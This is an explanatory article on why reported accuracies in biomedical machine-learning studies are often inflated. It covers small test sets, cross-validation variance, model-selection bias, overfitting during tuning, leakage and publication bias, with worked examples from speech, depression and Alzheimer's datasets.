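# Inflated accuracy in biomedical machine learning: small samples, overfitting, leakage and publication bias

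## What a reported accuracy estimates

Much of biomedical machine learning consists of training a classifier, a program that sorts people into groups, to tell patients with a disease from people without it. The program uses measurements such as brain scans, blood samples or voice recordings. The main result is usually the classifier's accuracy, the share of people it put in the right group, and this tends to be high. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies of Parkinson's disease. Among the 252 that gave an accuracy, the median for the best model was 95.3%. Later work often fails to reproduce such figures. We can't tell how inflated a figure is without knowing which quantity it was meant to estimate, and papers are often vague about that.

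### One small study from start to finish

A public dataset on Alzheimer's disease illustrates the parts. In *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) set up a challenge called ADReSS, in which research groups compete to recognise dementia from speech. The dataset contains recordings of 78 people with Alzheimer's disease and 78 controls matched for age and sex, all describing the same drawing. The recordings date from the 1980s, and the dataset is still widely used (*Beyond surface form*, 2025).

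Software turns each recording into numbers called features. The largest sets of acoustic features in ADReSS contain more than 6,000 features for each stretch of speech. Another set contains 34 language measures, such as the variety of words, taken from written transcripts. Three of the six feature sets contain many more features than there are people, which is normal in this field and causes a lot of trouble.

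The organisers put 54 patients and 54 controls into a training set and kept the other 24 patients and 24 controls as a test set. In training, an algorithm receives the features together with the diagnoses and adjusts its parameters until its predictions fit the diagnoses. It cannot learn some settings this way, such as how many decision trees to combine or how heavily to penalise complicated solutions. Analysts choose these settings by tuning, which usually means trying several values and keeping whichever predicts best on data left out of the training. The pipeline is the whole procedure from raw recording to prediction, including the choice of features, algorithm and settings.

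A test set of 48 people is small, and setting it aside leaves fewer people to train on. Cross-validation uses everyone for both training and testing. The analyst splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, repeats this for every part and averages the results. Luz and colleagues made each part a single person, so they trained on 107 people and tested on the remaining one, 108 times. Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value*, advise against parts that small because the estimates are worse overall, and suggest five or ten parts instead.

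Cross-validation can be used to tune a model or to measure its accuracy, but using the same cross-validation for both causes problems. If an analyst tries twenty settings and reports the best cross-validated score, the same patients' data have been used both to choose the setting and to evaluate it. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that any decision based on data must be evaluated on other data that played no part in it. Nested cross-validation follows this rule by repeating all the tuning inside each training part, so that no test part influences the choices it is used to evaluate.

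### Reading accuracy against the larger class

A simple linear classifier using the language measures correctly classified 36 of the 48 test participants (75%). Because the two groups are equal in size, giving everyone the same answer would have scored 50%. Groups are rarely this balanced. Varoquaux and Colliot describe a dataset with 10 cancer samples and 990 others, where labelling every sample as cancer-free gives 99% accuracy.

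The ADReSS classifier's accuracy could also be misleading outside the study. The classifier recognised 15 of the 24 patients (a sensitivity of 62.5%) and 21 of the 24 controls (a specificity of 87.5%). If it kept both rates among 1,000 older people, of whom 100 have dementia, its accuracy would rise from 75% in the study to about 85%, but calling everybody healthy would score 90%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, would be 75% in both settings, which avoids this particular problem.

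Many classifiers produce a score, and a diagnosis requires choosing a threshold for it. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on that choice. It is the probability that a random patient gets a higher score than a random person without the condition. With 24 patients and 24 controls there are 576 such pairs, and the AUC is the fraction that the classifier puts in the right order, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 whatever the proportion of patients, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Neither AUC nor balanced accuracy measures how likely a person who tests positive is to be ill. Varoquaux and Colliot give the example of a test with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a disease that one person in a thousand has. About 1% of those who test positive are ill.

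### Three quantities behind one number

Suppose a paper reports 75% accuracy for a classifier. A hospital that wants to install the classifier will read this as a statement about that one fitted model. The hospital cares about the model's true accuracy, which is the share of new patients from the same population that the model would classify correctly. A test set that nobody touched during development estimates it directly.

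A researcher comparing methods instead wants to know a pipeline's average accuracy over all the training sets it could have been given. If the organisers of ADReSS had recruited a different 108 people for training, the same pipeline would have produced a somewhat better or worse model. Cross-validation estimates the average over such models rather than the accuracy of the one that was fitted. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved this for ordinary linear regression. The true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the fitted line and the data. For a given set of features, coefficients and residuals are statistically independent, so a low cross-validated error gives no information about whether this particular fit is more accurate than average. The proof does not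 cover the classifiers in most medical studies, but earlier researchers had already noticed that cross-validation results are only weakly related to the accuracy of the individual model.

Readers may also mistake the reported accuracy for the accuracy in a different population, such as patients at another hospital, on another scanner or in another country. Splitting the original data cannot estimate this, because every part comes from the same source. Varoquaux and Colliot point out that research volunteers tend to be better off than the general population, and that a study of Alzheimer's disease may exclude people with vascular abnormalities whom a clinic would have to see. Measuring accuracy in a different population requires external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from another place, time or study. Pinto Neto and Pinho found external validation in 20 of their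 264 studies. A fall in accuracy at this step does not prove that the original figure was inflated, because a model's true accuracy can be 85% in the original population and 70% in another.

Inflation concerns the first two quantities and is measured by optimism, which is reported accuracy minus true accuracy, averaged over repetitions of the study or of the selection that produced the report. Because optimism is an average, one study is not enough to measure it. On one set of acoustic features in ADReSS, a classifier that copies the diagnosis of the most similar training example got 57.4% in cross-validation and 45.8% on the test set, while the linear classifier went from 56.5% to 62.5%. Luz and colleagues ran thirty combinations of features and algorithm, and the average accuracy rose from about 54% in cross-validation to 60% on the test set. All thirty were tested on the same 48 people,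 who may have been easier to classify, so the rise does not show that cross-validation is pessimistic by six points.

### What can push the figure away from the truth

That last gap may be only chance error, the difference between measured and true accuracy that comes from who happened to be in the test set. Chance error is as likely to raise the measured accuracy as to lower it. In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, even dummy classifiers that ignored every measurement could appear accurate in small test samples.

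Model-selection bias arises when an analyst compares several pipelines, picks the one with the best measured score and reports that same score. The chosen pipeline is probably good, but its score probably also reflects luck that will not recur. Of the thirty ADReSS combinations, the one with the highest test accuracy scored 79.2% on the test set but only 60.2% in cross-validation. The organisers chose their published baseline by cross-validation score, and its test accuracy was 75%. Reporting the highest of the thirty test scores would have added four points.

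Overfitting means fitting the noise in the available data, which makes performance on new data worse. It inflates the reported accuracy only if the score comes from data that shaped the model. Mendelson, Zuluaga and colleagues (2016), in *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines*, distinguish between model-selection bias, which is present as soon as there are two candidates to choose from, and overfitting, which begins when adding candidates leads to a choice that does worse on new patients. The phrase "overfitting to the test set" means that the analyst's choices have followed the noise in the test set.

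Leakage occurs when the training or the predictors use information that would not be available for a new patient. For example, if recordings of the same speaker are in both the training and test sets, the classifier can recognise the voice instead of the disease.

Selective reporting and publication bias both affect which results readers see. In selective reporting, authors present their better results and omit others, such as a less favourable metric or a second split of the data. Model-selection bias does not require any omission. If a paper reports all thirty of its results and headlines the best, the headline figure is still too high. Publication bias occurs when studies with better results are more likely to be published. The published studies can then mislead as a group even if each is sound.

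| Cause | Bias or noise | Who causes it | Does it shrink as the sample grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance error | Noise | Nobody; it comes with any finite test set | Yes |
| Model-selection bias | Upward bias | The analyst, or a whole field trying pipelines on one dataset | Yes |
| Overfitting | Lowers true accuracy; biases the report if the score comes from data used in fitting | The analyst | Yes |
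| Leakage | Bias, usually upward | The analyst, or whoever assembled the data | Depends on the type |
| Selective reporting | Upward bias | The analyst, as author | Mostly |
| Publication bias | Upward bias in the literature as a whole | Authors who shelve weak results, and journals | Mostly |

Chance error has no direction, so by itself it does not make reported accuracies optimistic. It becomes bias when somebody keeps the lucky results and discards the unlucky ones, as happens with the selective causes in the table. This is why most of the effects in the table shrink together as the number of patients grows. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, model both the spread of measured accuracies and the inflation from overfitting to the test set as proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of patients, so in their model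 four times the patients would halve both.

Whether a larger sample reduces the harm from leakage depends on the type of leakage. If the analyst picks features using all the data, including the test patients, the harm shrinks as the sample grows because chance patterns fade. But if one of the predictors is a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis, the classifier will look just as accurate with a hundred thousand records as with a hundred, and will be just as useless for a new patient.

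### Why more patients should not hurt

The sample also affects true accuracy. A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of training patients. (Some authors use the term instead for a plot of progress during a single training run.) *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) formally defines each point as the average accuracy over all possible training sets of that size, so the curve shows the pipeline's average accuracy as a function of *n*.

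In a few toy problems the curve has an exact formula. Take one measurement, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the probability of disease equal the measurement. A classifier copies the diagnosis of the nearest training patient. Viering and Loog quote its expected error as

1/3 + (3*n* + 5) / (2(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)).

The accuracy is 50% with one training patient, 61% with three and 66% with ten, and it never exceeds 66.7%. The best possible rule, which diagnoses disease whenever the measurement exceeds one half, would get 75%. The accuracy at which a learning curve levels off therefore depends on the pipeline as well as the disease.

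For real data, researchers usually fit a power law. Saidi and colleagues write accuracy as *A* + *αn^β*, with *α* and *β* negative, so accuracy rises towards the limit *A* ever more slowly as the sample size *n* grows. With the values from one of their simulations, accuracy is 65% at 20 patients, 72% at 50 and 77% at 500, against a limit of 78%. Viering and Loog regard the formula as a good candidate but do not claim that it is universal. Because accuracy rises with sample size, cross-validation typically overstates the error a little, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes. Five-fold cross-validation on 108 people, for example, trains each model on only about 86.

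The learning curve should not fall, because a pipeline with 500 patients could discard 400 of them at random and do as well, on average, as it would have done with 100. If it does worse with all 500, it is using the extra data badly. Some linear classifiers do get worse as the number of training patients approaches the number of features, because their estimates become unstable there, and then recover as the number grows further. A well-chosen penalty on large coefficients can remove this dip. Others get worse and do not recover, which can happen when the model has the wrong form for the problem and the training optimises something other than accuracy. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a large database of learning curves, shows that such declines are more common than researchers had thought and that putting the features on a common scale can reduce them. But these are faults of particular pipelines, and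 the temporary dip occurs at a different sample size in each study, depending on the number of features. They give little reason to expect accuracy to decline with sample size across a literature that uses many different methods. Yet larger studies often report lower accuracies, as they tend to in the surveys of brain-disorder classifiers that Saidi and colleagues examined.

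## Chance error in small test sets

Small studies would report more extreme accuracies than large ones even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 70% and a team tests it on 60 new patients. The team should expect 42 correct answers but could easily get 38 or 47, depending on which patients happened to take part.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Give each test patient a score of 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a true accuracy of *p*, the score is 1 with probability *p*, so its average is *p*. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). If the patients are independent of each other, their variances add up, so the number of correct answers among *n* patients has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). The accuracy is this number divided by *n*, and dividing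 a quantity by *n* divides its variance by *n*². That leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the gap between measured and true accuracy:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 60 patients and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3/60) = 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points. About 95% of measured accuracies fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so the measured accuracy will usually be between 58% and 82%. The chance of measuring 80% or more is about 6%, and the chance of measuring 60% or less is about the same. With 600 patients, the standard error is 1.9 points and the range is 66–74%. Ten times as many patients reduce the standard error only about threefold, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of patients.

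Once the classifier is finished, the chance error depends only on its true accuracy, *p*, and the number of test patients. The algorithm, the number of features and the size of the training set affect the error only by changing *p*. The error is largest when the true accuracy is 50% (6.5 points with 60 patients) and smaller near the extremes (3.9 points at 90%). It is also larger for any measure that uses only some of the patients. If 30 of the 60 have the disease, a sensitivity of 70% has a standard error of 8.4 points.

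The patients have to be independent. Ten recordings from each of 60 people do not count as 600 patients, because a classifier that gets one of a person's recordings wrong will probably get the others wrong too.

### Why cross-validation does not escape the limit

If a team has only 60 patients, holding out 20 for testing would give a standard error of 10 points. Cross-validation does better by testing all 60, but repeating it with new random splits only produces more predictions about the same people. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, proved that one part of the variance of a cross-validated estimate depends on which people are in the sample and the other on how they were split. Repetition can reduce only the second part.

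The error is usually somewhat larger than the formula suggests, because the parts of the data, called folds, are not independent. Each patient is tested once but also helps to train the models that classify everyone in the other folds, so one unusual patient can change many results. Bates and colleagues write the variance of the estimate with *K* folds as

*a*₁/*n* + (*n*/*K* − 1)*a*₂/*n* + (*n* − *n*/*K*)*a*₃/*n*.

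Here *a*₁ is the variance of a single patient's outcome, *a*₂ the covariance (the tendency to vary together) of two outcomes in the same fold, and *a*₃ the covariance of two outcomes in different folds. The first term is the simple formula. The covariances are typically positive, and even small ones matter because there are so many pairs of patients. With 60 patients, a correlation of 0.01 between every two outcomes would raise the standard error from 5.9 to 7.5 points.

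Analysts who compute error bars from a single cross-validation usually ignore these covariances. Bates and colleagues simulated datasets of 90 people and 1,000 features, four of which predicted the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. No general formula fixes this because, as *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) explains, no variance estimator is unbiased for every kind of data.

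Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every fold a single patient. O'Connell and Speiser find that, under reasonable conditions on the model, it has the smallest variance of any scheme that divides the data into equal folds. It nevertheless has a reputation for especially erratic results, and *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the usual explanation that its training sets are nearly identical. Its results do vary widely in practice, but researchers tend to choose it when they have few patients, and any method would give variable results then.

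Leave-one-out has a different defect, which lowers measured performance. Suppose that 30 of the 60 people are patients and 30 are controls. Leaving out a patient gives a training set of 29 patients and 30 controls, and leaving out a control gives 30 patients and 29 controls. A useless classifier that always predicts the more common diagnosis in its training set would be wrong all 60 times. Real classifiers lean towards the more common class too, though less strongly. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports tests of leave-one-out on random data, where the AUC should average 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23 and random forests 0.48. Removing a randomly chosen person of the opposite class to the one left out from each training set corrected the problem.

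### Error bars in brain imaging

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) gave an early warning from brain imaging about the size of these errors. Varoquaux simulated two groups of people whose measurements overlapped just enough for a linear classifier to reach 75% accuracy. He cross-validated the classifier on a small dataset, measured its real accuracy on 10,000 new cases, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. Based on the simulations and results from real brain scans, he suggested expecting errors of about ±15 points with 30 cases, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000. These ranges cover the middle 90% of results.

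The simple formula gives ±7 points for 100 cases, which Varoquaux treats as the best case. Most of the error remained when Varoquaux replaced the classifier with a perfect rule that needed no training, so unstable training was not the main cause. The usual error bars, calculated from the spread of results across folds, are misleading. The table compares them with the actual errors in the simulations, for leave-one-out and for 50 random splits that each hold out 20% of the data.

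| Cases | Leave-one-out: calculated | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 random splits: calculated | 50 random splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

Random splits had slightly smaller actual errors than leave-one-out, which seems to conflict with the theory of O'Connell and Speiser. The difference disappeared with the perfect rule, so it probably comes from training this particular classifier, which had to learn from at least 100 features. The calculated error bars are a bigger problem, because an analyst who treats fifty splits as fifty independent measurements will report an error of ±2 points when it is really ±8.

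Varoquaux also collected the sample sizes of 642 brain-imaging studies. The median was 89, so the typical study's chance error is roughly ten percentage points in either direction.

### The depression experiment

Simulated data may be simpler than data from real patients. In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, Flint and colleagues (2021) drew thousands of small studies from one large real dataset. The dataset came from a competition in which 49 teams tried to recognise depression from structural brain scans. The best team reached a balanced accuracy of 65% on people whose diagnoses the organisers had withheld, although many earlier small studies had reported 80% or more.

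Flint and colleagues used scans from 934 patients and 934 controls. Each scan provided 58,255 features, and a linear classifier trained and tested on the full dataset reached 61% accuracy. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each size from 4 to 150 people, always with equal numbers of patients and controls, and ran leave-one-out cross-validation on each sample. At 20 people, the accuracies ranged from 10% to 95%. At 60 people, they ranged from 32% to 82%, with an average of 58% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The simple binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 6.4 points for that average, so the observed spread was a little wider, as expected when folds are dependent.

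A small study has both a small training set and a small test set, and cross-validation cannot separate their effects. Flint and colleagues therefore varied the size of one set at a time. First they trained classifiers on small samples and tested each on 300 people. Then they trained one classifier on 1,254 people and tested it on small samples from a separate pool of 300.

| What was small | Accuracies with 20 people | Accuracies with 100 people | Share reaching 70%, with 20 / 100 people |
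|---|---|---|---|
| Whole study (leave-one-out) | 10–95% | 35–81% | 13% / 2% |
| Training set only | 32–69% | 51–70% | 0% / 0% |
| Test set only | 35–95% | 51–79% | 30% / 13% |

Small training sets produced some bad classifiers but almost never a result of 70% or more. Small test sets often produced such results, even though the classifier was always the same. This pattern also appeared with 48 other pipelines and with the dummy classifier, whose guesses scored from 15% to 85% on test sets of 20.

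The 30% and 13% in the last row depend on the fixed classifier's average accuracy, which was 66% on its pool of 300 people, according to the preprint's supplementary tables. A score of 70% was therefore only four points above its average, and a classifier that averaged 61% would have reached 70% less often. The gap between 66% and 61% may be partly chance, since the standard error with 300 people is 2.7 points. The range for 100 people is a little too narrow, because samples of 100 from the same 300 people overlap.

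Flint and colleagues conclude that a promising model needs a large test set more than a large training set. Their results support this well for their own classifier, whose average accuracy on the 300 people rose only from 59% with 20 training cases to 64% with 100. The conclusion wouldn't hold for a pipeline whose accuracy is still rising steeply as training data is added.

### Why this error creates no optimism by itself

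With 20 people, the best of 1,000 attempts reached 95% accuracy and the worst reached 10%. Flint and colleagues describe the effect as symmetrical. The average leave-one-out accuracy was between 55% and 60% at every sample size they tabulate from 10 to 150 people, slightly below the 61% from the full dataset. The dummy classifier averaged 47% with 20 people when it should have averaged 50%. This shortfall is expected from the defect of leave-one-out, because leaving out one person from a balanced group of 20 leaves 9 people with the same diagnosis among the other 19, and 9/19 is 47%.

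Small samples therefore made the results unreliable but not optimistic. Flint and colleagues write that small test sets may explain many of the highly optimistic results in the literature, and that low results are less likely to be published. Their explanation depends on this selective publication. If every team with 60 patients and a true accuracy of 70% published its result, the published average would be 70%. If only teams that measured at least 75% published, it would be about 77.5%.

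Suppose researchers fix one pipeline in advance for a single small study, and a journal agrees to publish the result before anyone has seen it. The classifier gets 48 of 60 patients right, or 80%. Repetitions of the same study would average the true accuracy, so the result's optimism is zero. The 80% may well be ten points too high, but it may also be too low, and the study's small size alone doesn't make either more likely.

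A reader could still have good reason to expect a lower figure. If twenty large studies of the same disease had found accuracies near 65%, luck would be a likely explanation for an 80%. But that argument relies on knowledge about the disease, and it would also make bad luck a likely explanation for a lone result of 50%. Readers can also become too optimistic by remembering this study because it scored 80% and forgetting an equally careful one that scored 62%.

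The baseline from the ADReSS speech challenge is a small-sample result that was nearly free of selection for high scores. The organisers needed a baseline whether its accuracy was high or low, and they chose it without using the test scores. Its accuracy of 75% on 48 people is uncertain by about 12 points either way, but the small test set is no reason to expect the true accuracy to be lower than 75%.

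### Intervals and sample-size planning

Chance error can't be removed from a finished study, but researchers can estimate its size with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such ranges would contain the true accuracy. The simplest version, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured accuracy, and the standard error is itself calculated from that accuracy. This works badly in small samples. For example, if a classifier gets 10 out of 10 patients right, the calculated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

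The Wilson interval instead includes every true accuracy *p* for which the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, with the standard error calculated from that *p*. For 10 out of 10, the interval runs from 72% to 100%. For the lone study's 48 out of 60, it runs from 68% to 88%, which includes the true accuracy of 70% in the running example.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested methods for calculating confidence intervals on simulated samples based on the outputs of 19 real models in each of 12 classification tasks. With only 10 test cases, Wilson intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals from the percentile bootstrap, which redraws the test cases with replacement thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results, did so 91% of the time. The difference hardly mattered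 with 25 or more cases, and the bootstrap also works for measures such as the AUC. The Wald interval did poorly, and the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. At 50 cases, intervals for accuracy failed badly only when the classes were unequal in size.

These methods suit a finished model and a separate test set. For cross-validation, Bates and colleagues propose repeatedly setting aside one fold, cross-validating on the rest, and using the gap between the two results to estimate the error. Their method, which is meant to widen the interval, shares the name "nested cross-validation" with the procedure that keeps tuning from biasing the accuracy estimate. In many of their examples, it brought the interval's coverage close to the intended level. Neither kind of interval corrects for selection, so if 80% was the best of thirty results, the interval around it tends to be too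 high.

Many imaging papers give no confidence interval. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined the 221 papers on segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours, from the 2023 edition of MICCAI, a leading medical-imaging conference. Only one reported confidence intervals. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, added 126 classification papers from the same year. More than half of the papers reported no uncertainty, and among the classification papers that did, 12% gave confidence intervals. Standard deviations were more common, but no classification paper calculated one on an independent test set. Some calculated it across cross-validation folds, which produces the misleadingly small error bars that Varoquaux measured. According to André and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence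 intervals when they submit AI-enabled devices for approval.

A team planning a validation study can choose its precision in advance. Solving the standard-error formula for *n* gives

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1.96/*h*)²,

where *p* is the expected accuracy and *h* is the acceptable error on either side. An expected accuracy of 70% requires 323 patients for ±5 points and 2,017 for ±2. At 80%, ±5 points takes 246 patients, which agrees with the roughly 250 cases that André and colleagues found for a typical classification task. If sensitivity matters, the calculation applies to the people with the disease alone. A team that expects a sensitivity of 70% and wants it to within 5 points needs 323 of them, and if one person in ten has the disease, it must recruit about 3,230 people.

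Showing that a new method beats an old one often takes more test images. In the MICCAI classification papers that had a test set, the median test set had 500 images, and the median gap in accuracy between the best two methods was one percentage point. An accuracy of 80% measured on 500 images has a standard error of 1.8 points. Testing both methods on the same images helps, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. Christodoulou and colleagues accounted for this, but they had to estimate how often both methods were right because the papers did not report it. In 86% of the classification papers they could analyse, the probability that the runner-up was in fact at least as good as the top method exceeded 5%. They calculate that supporting a one-point improvement would take at least eight times the median number of test images, or about 4,000.

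## Reporting the best of many models

When the team with 60 patients tries several pipelines and reports the highest score, chance error biases that score upward. A short calculation gives the size of this model-selection bias.

### The best of *k* scores

Suppose the team tries 20 pipelines, each with a true accuracy of 70%. Every measured accuracy is then 70% plus an error of typically 5.9 points, the standard error for 60 patients. The errors average about zero across the 20 pipelines, but the largest of them is nearly always positive. If the errors roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

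expected best score ≈ *p* + *m_k* × standard error.

Here *p* is the true accuracy and *m_k* is the average value of the largest of *k* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 draws *m_k* is 1.87, so the best pipeline should score about 70 + 1.87 × 5.9 = 81%. All 11 extra points are optimism, because that pipeline will classify only 70% of new patients correctly.

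This assumes that the 20 scores are independent. In practice all the pipelines face the same 60 patients, and a patient with an unusual scan will mislead many of them at once. If any two scores have a correlation of *ρ*, each error consists of a part that all the pipelines share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every score together, so it has no influence on which pipeline wins, and it averages zero over repetitions of the study. Only the separate part inflates the best score, and its standard deviation is √(1 − *ρ*) times the standard error:

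expected best score ≈ *p* + *m_k* × √(1 − *ρ*) × standard error.

With a correlation of 0.75, the square root is 0.5, so the optimism halves and the best of 20 pipelines should score about 75.5%. Two pipelines with 70% accuracy have this correlation if they disagree on roughly 6 of the 60 patients. To have a correlation of zero, they would have to disagree on about 25, which is unlikely for variants of the same approach.

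| Pipelines tried | *m_k* | Expected best score, independent | Expected best score, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 73% | 72% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 77% | 73% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 81% | 75.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85% | 77% |

Going from one pipeline to five inflates the best score more than going from 20 to 100. A larger sample reduces the inflation because it lowers the standard error. With 600 patients, the best of 20 independent pipelines should score 73.5% instead of 81%.

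### A better pipeline with an inflated score

Real pipelines are not equally good, and picking the highest score usually finds one that is better than average. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 pipelines vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and their errors are correlated at 0.75 as before. The measured scores then vary because of both real differences (3 points) and luck (half of 5.9, or about 3 points). The variances add, and the best score averages about 78%. Since real differences and luck contribute about equally to the spread, they also contribute about equally to the winner's 8-point lead over the average pipeline, and its true accuracy averages about 74%.

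With 600 patients, chance adds less than one point to the spread. The best score averages about 76%, and the winning model's true accuracy averages about 75%. Having ten times as many patients improves the choice of model and lowers the reported accuracy, even without any benefit from the additional training data.

Both cases involve model-selection bias but no overfitting. Adding more pipelines of the same kind would keep improving the winner's true accuracy, though by less than the increase in its score. Choosing among more pipelines leads to overfitting only if the added ones are worse on average but their scores vary enough for them to win by luck.

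### Tuning on pure noise

The clearest way to measure the bias is to use data with no real pattern. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated at least 1,000 such datasets. Each had 40 samples in two equal groups, with 6,000 random numbers per sample in place of gene activity measurements. The true accuracy of any classifier was therefore 50%.

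Varma and Simon first tuned a shrunken-centroids classifier, which pulls each group's average profile towards the overall mean, then assigns a sample to the group whose average is closer. They tried a range of values for a single setting, the strength of the pull, and kept the one with the best cross-validated accuracy. That accuracy averaged 62.2% and exceeded 70% in nearly a fifth of the datasets. They also tuned two settings of a support vector machine, which separates two groups by the widest possible gap, and the best accuracy averaged 58.3%. On 20,000 new samples, both classifiers were right half the time.

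Each analysis used cross-validation, and the one with the support vector machine also repeated feature selection in every fold. The only mistake was to report the score used to choose the settings. Varma and Simon explain that if *k* settings are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the probability that the best estimate is too high is 1 − (1/2)^*k*, or 97% for five settings. This assumes that the estimates are independent. Estimates for neighbouring values of one setting certainly aren't, but the bias in the simulations was still large.

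Much smaller biases appeared on real data. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared two ways of tuning a classifier on 13 standard datasets, several of them medical. One tuned two settings once on all the data and then cross-validated with those settings fixed, while the other repeated the tuning inside every fold. Tuning once gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, but the median difference was 0.2 percentage points and the largest, on breast cancer data, was 1.2 points.

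These datasets had at least 140 training cases and usually several hundred, and most contained a strong signal. Careless tuning of two settings in a study of that size therefore can't explain accuracies that are ten points too high. Cawley and Talbot worry about comparisons between algorithms, where the differences are often as small as the bias. The bias doesn't cancel out in such comparisons. On a heart disease dataset, a popular shortcut that fixes the settings after tuning on the first five splits of the data inflated one classifier's accuracy by 1.0 points and another's by 0.3.

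### When a wider search makes the choice worse

Cawley and Talbot also showed that choosing a classifier's settings can cause overfitting. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases each and let an optimiser adjust the settings step by step to reduce the cross-validated error. The average error on new data fell at first but began to rise after 30 to 40 steps, while the cross-validated error kept falling.

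On the 13 real datasets, they compared a simple version of the classifier with a flexible one. The simple version had two settings to tune, one of which controlled how quickly the similarity between two cases fades with distance. The flexible version had a separate setting of this kind for each feature. Since the simple version is a special case of the flexible one, perfect tuning would make the flexible version at least as good. The flexible version scored better in tuning on 11 of the 13 datasets, but it had a higher test error on 10 of them. On the heart disease data, with 13 features and 170 training patients, the test error was 16.7% for the simple version and 22.8% for the flexible one.

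The six points lost on the heart data are a loss of true accuracy, which a clean test set would show but couldn't fix. A team could avoid the loss by tuning fewer settings, stopping the search early or averaging over several good settings. Losses this severe may be unusual. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite a large reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), who found that overfitting during tuning was common but usually mild, though it occasionally led to a worse choice than the default settings.

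### 264 pipelines for Alzheimer's disease

Research groups choose between whole pipelines as well as settings. Mendelson and colleagues measured how this choice affects Alzheimer's research, using brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a public collection that most studies in the field use. They built 48 sets of features, which differed in how software measured the grey matter, how it divided the brain into regions and whether it used only the temporal lobes. They combined these with six algorithms and left out 24 combinations that could not work, which gave 264 pipelines.

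The pipelines had two tasks. The first, detection, was to distinguish 252 people with Alzheimer's disease from 372 healthy controls. The second, prognosis, was harder. Among people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia, the pipelines had to distinguish 135 who later developed Alzheimer's disease from 230 who remained stable for at least two years.

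To measure the bias, Mendelson and colleagues randomly drew two groups of equal size with nobody in common and cross-validated all 264 pipelines in each. They picked the most accurate pipeline in the first group and looked up its accuracy in the second. The second group had no influence on the choice, so the pipeline's accuracy there was free of selection bias, and the difference between its two accuracies estimated the bias. They then swapped the groups and averaged the two differences. They repeated this procedure 2,000 times for each sample size.

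The bias was roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, as the best-of-*k* formula suggests when luck accounts for most of the differences between scores. It also rose almost linearly with the noise in the difference between two pipelines' scores, which excludes noise that all pipelines share. Repeating the cross-validation with new splits reduced the bias, but further repetitions soon stopped helping. For the same computing time, a few folds with many repetitions gave less bias than many folds with few repetitions.

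For prognosis with 160 people, the best and worst pipelines were about 16 points apart in the group used for ranking. The same pipelines were about 6 points apart in the other group, so most of the apparent difference in quality was luck.

To measure how much of the progress from trying more pipelines was real, Mendelson and colleagues compared the winner from a larger pool with a single pipeline picked at random, averaging over all possible pools of each size. Apparent progress is the increase in accuracy in the ranking group, and true progress is the increase in the other group. For prognosis, true progress was never more than half of apparent progress at any sample size they tried. For detection, it was more than half once the sample exceeded 150 people. Detection is easier, and the pipelines' real accuracies varied more, from about 70% to 90% compared with 60% to 70% for prognosis, so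 luck had less influence on which pipeline won.

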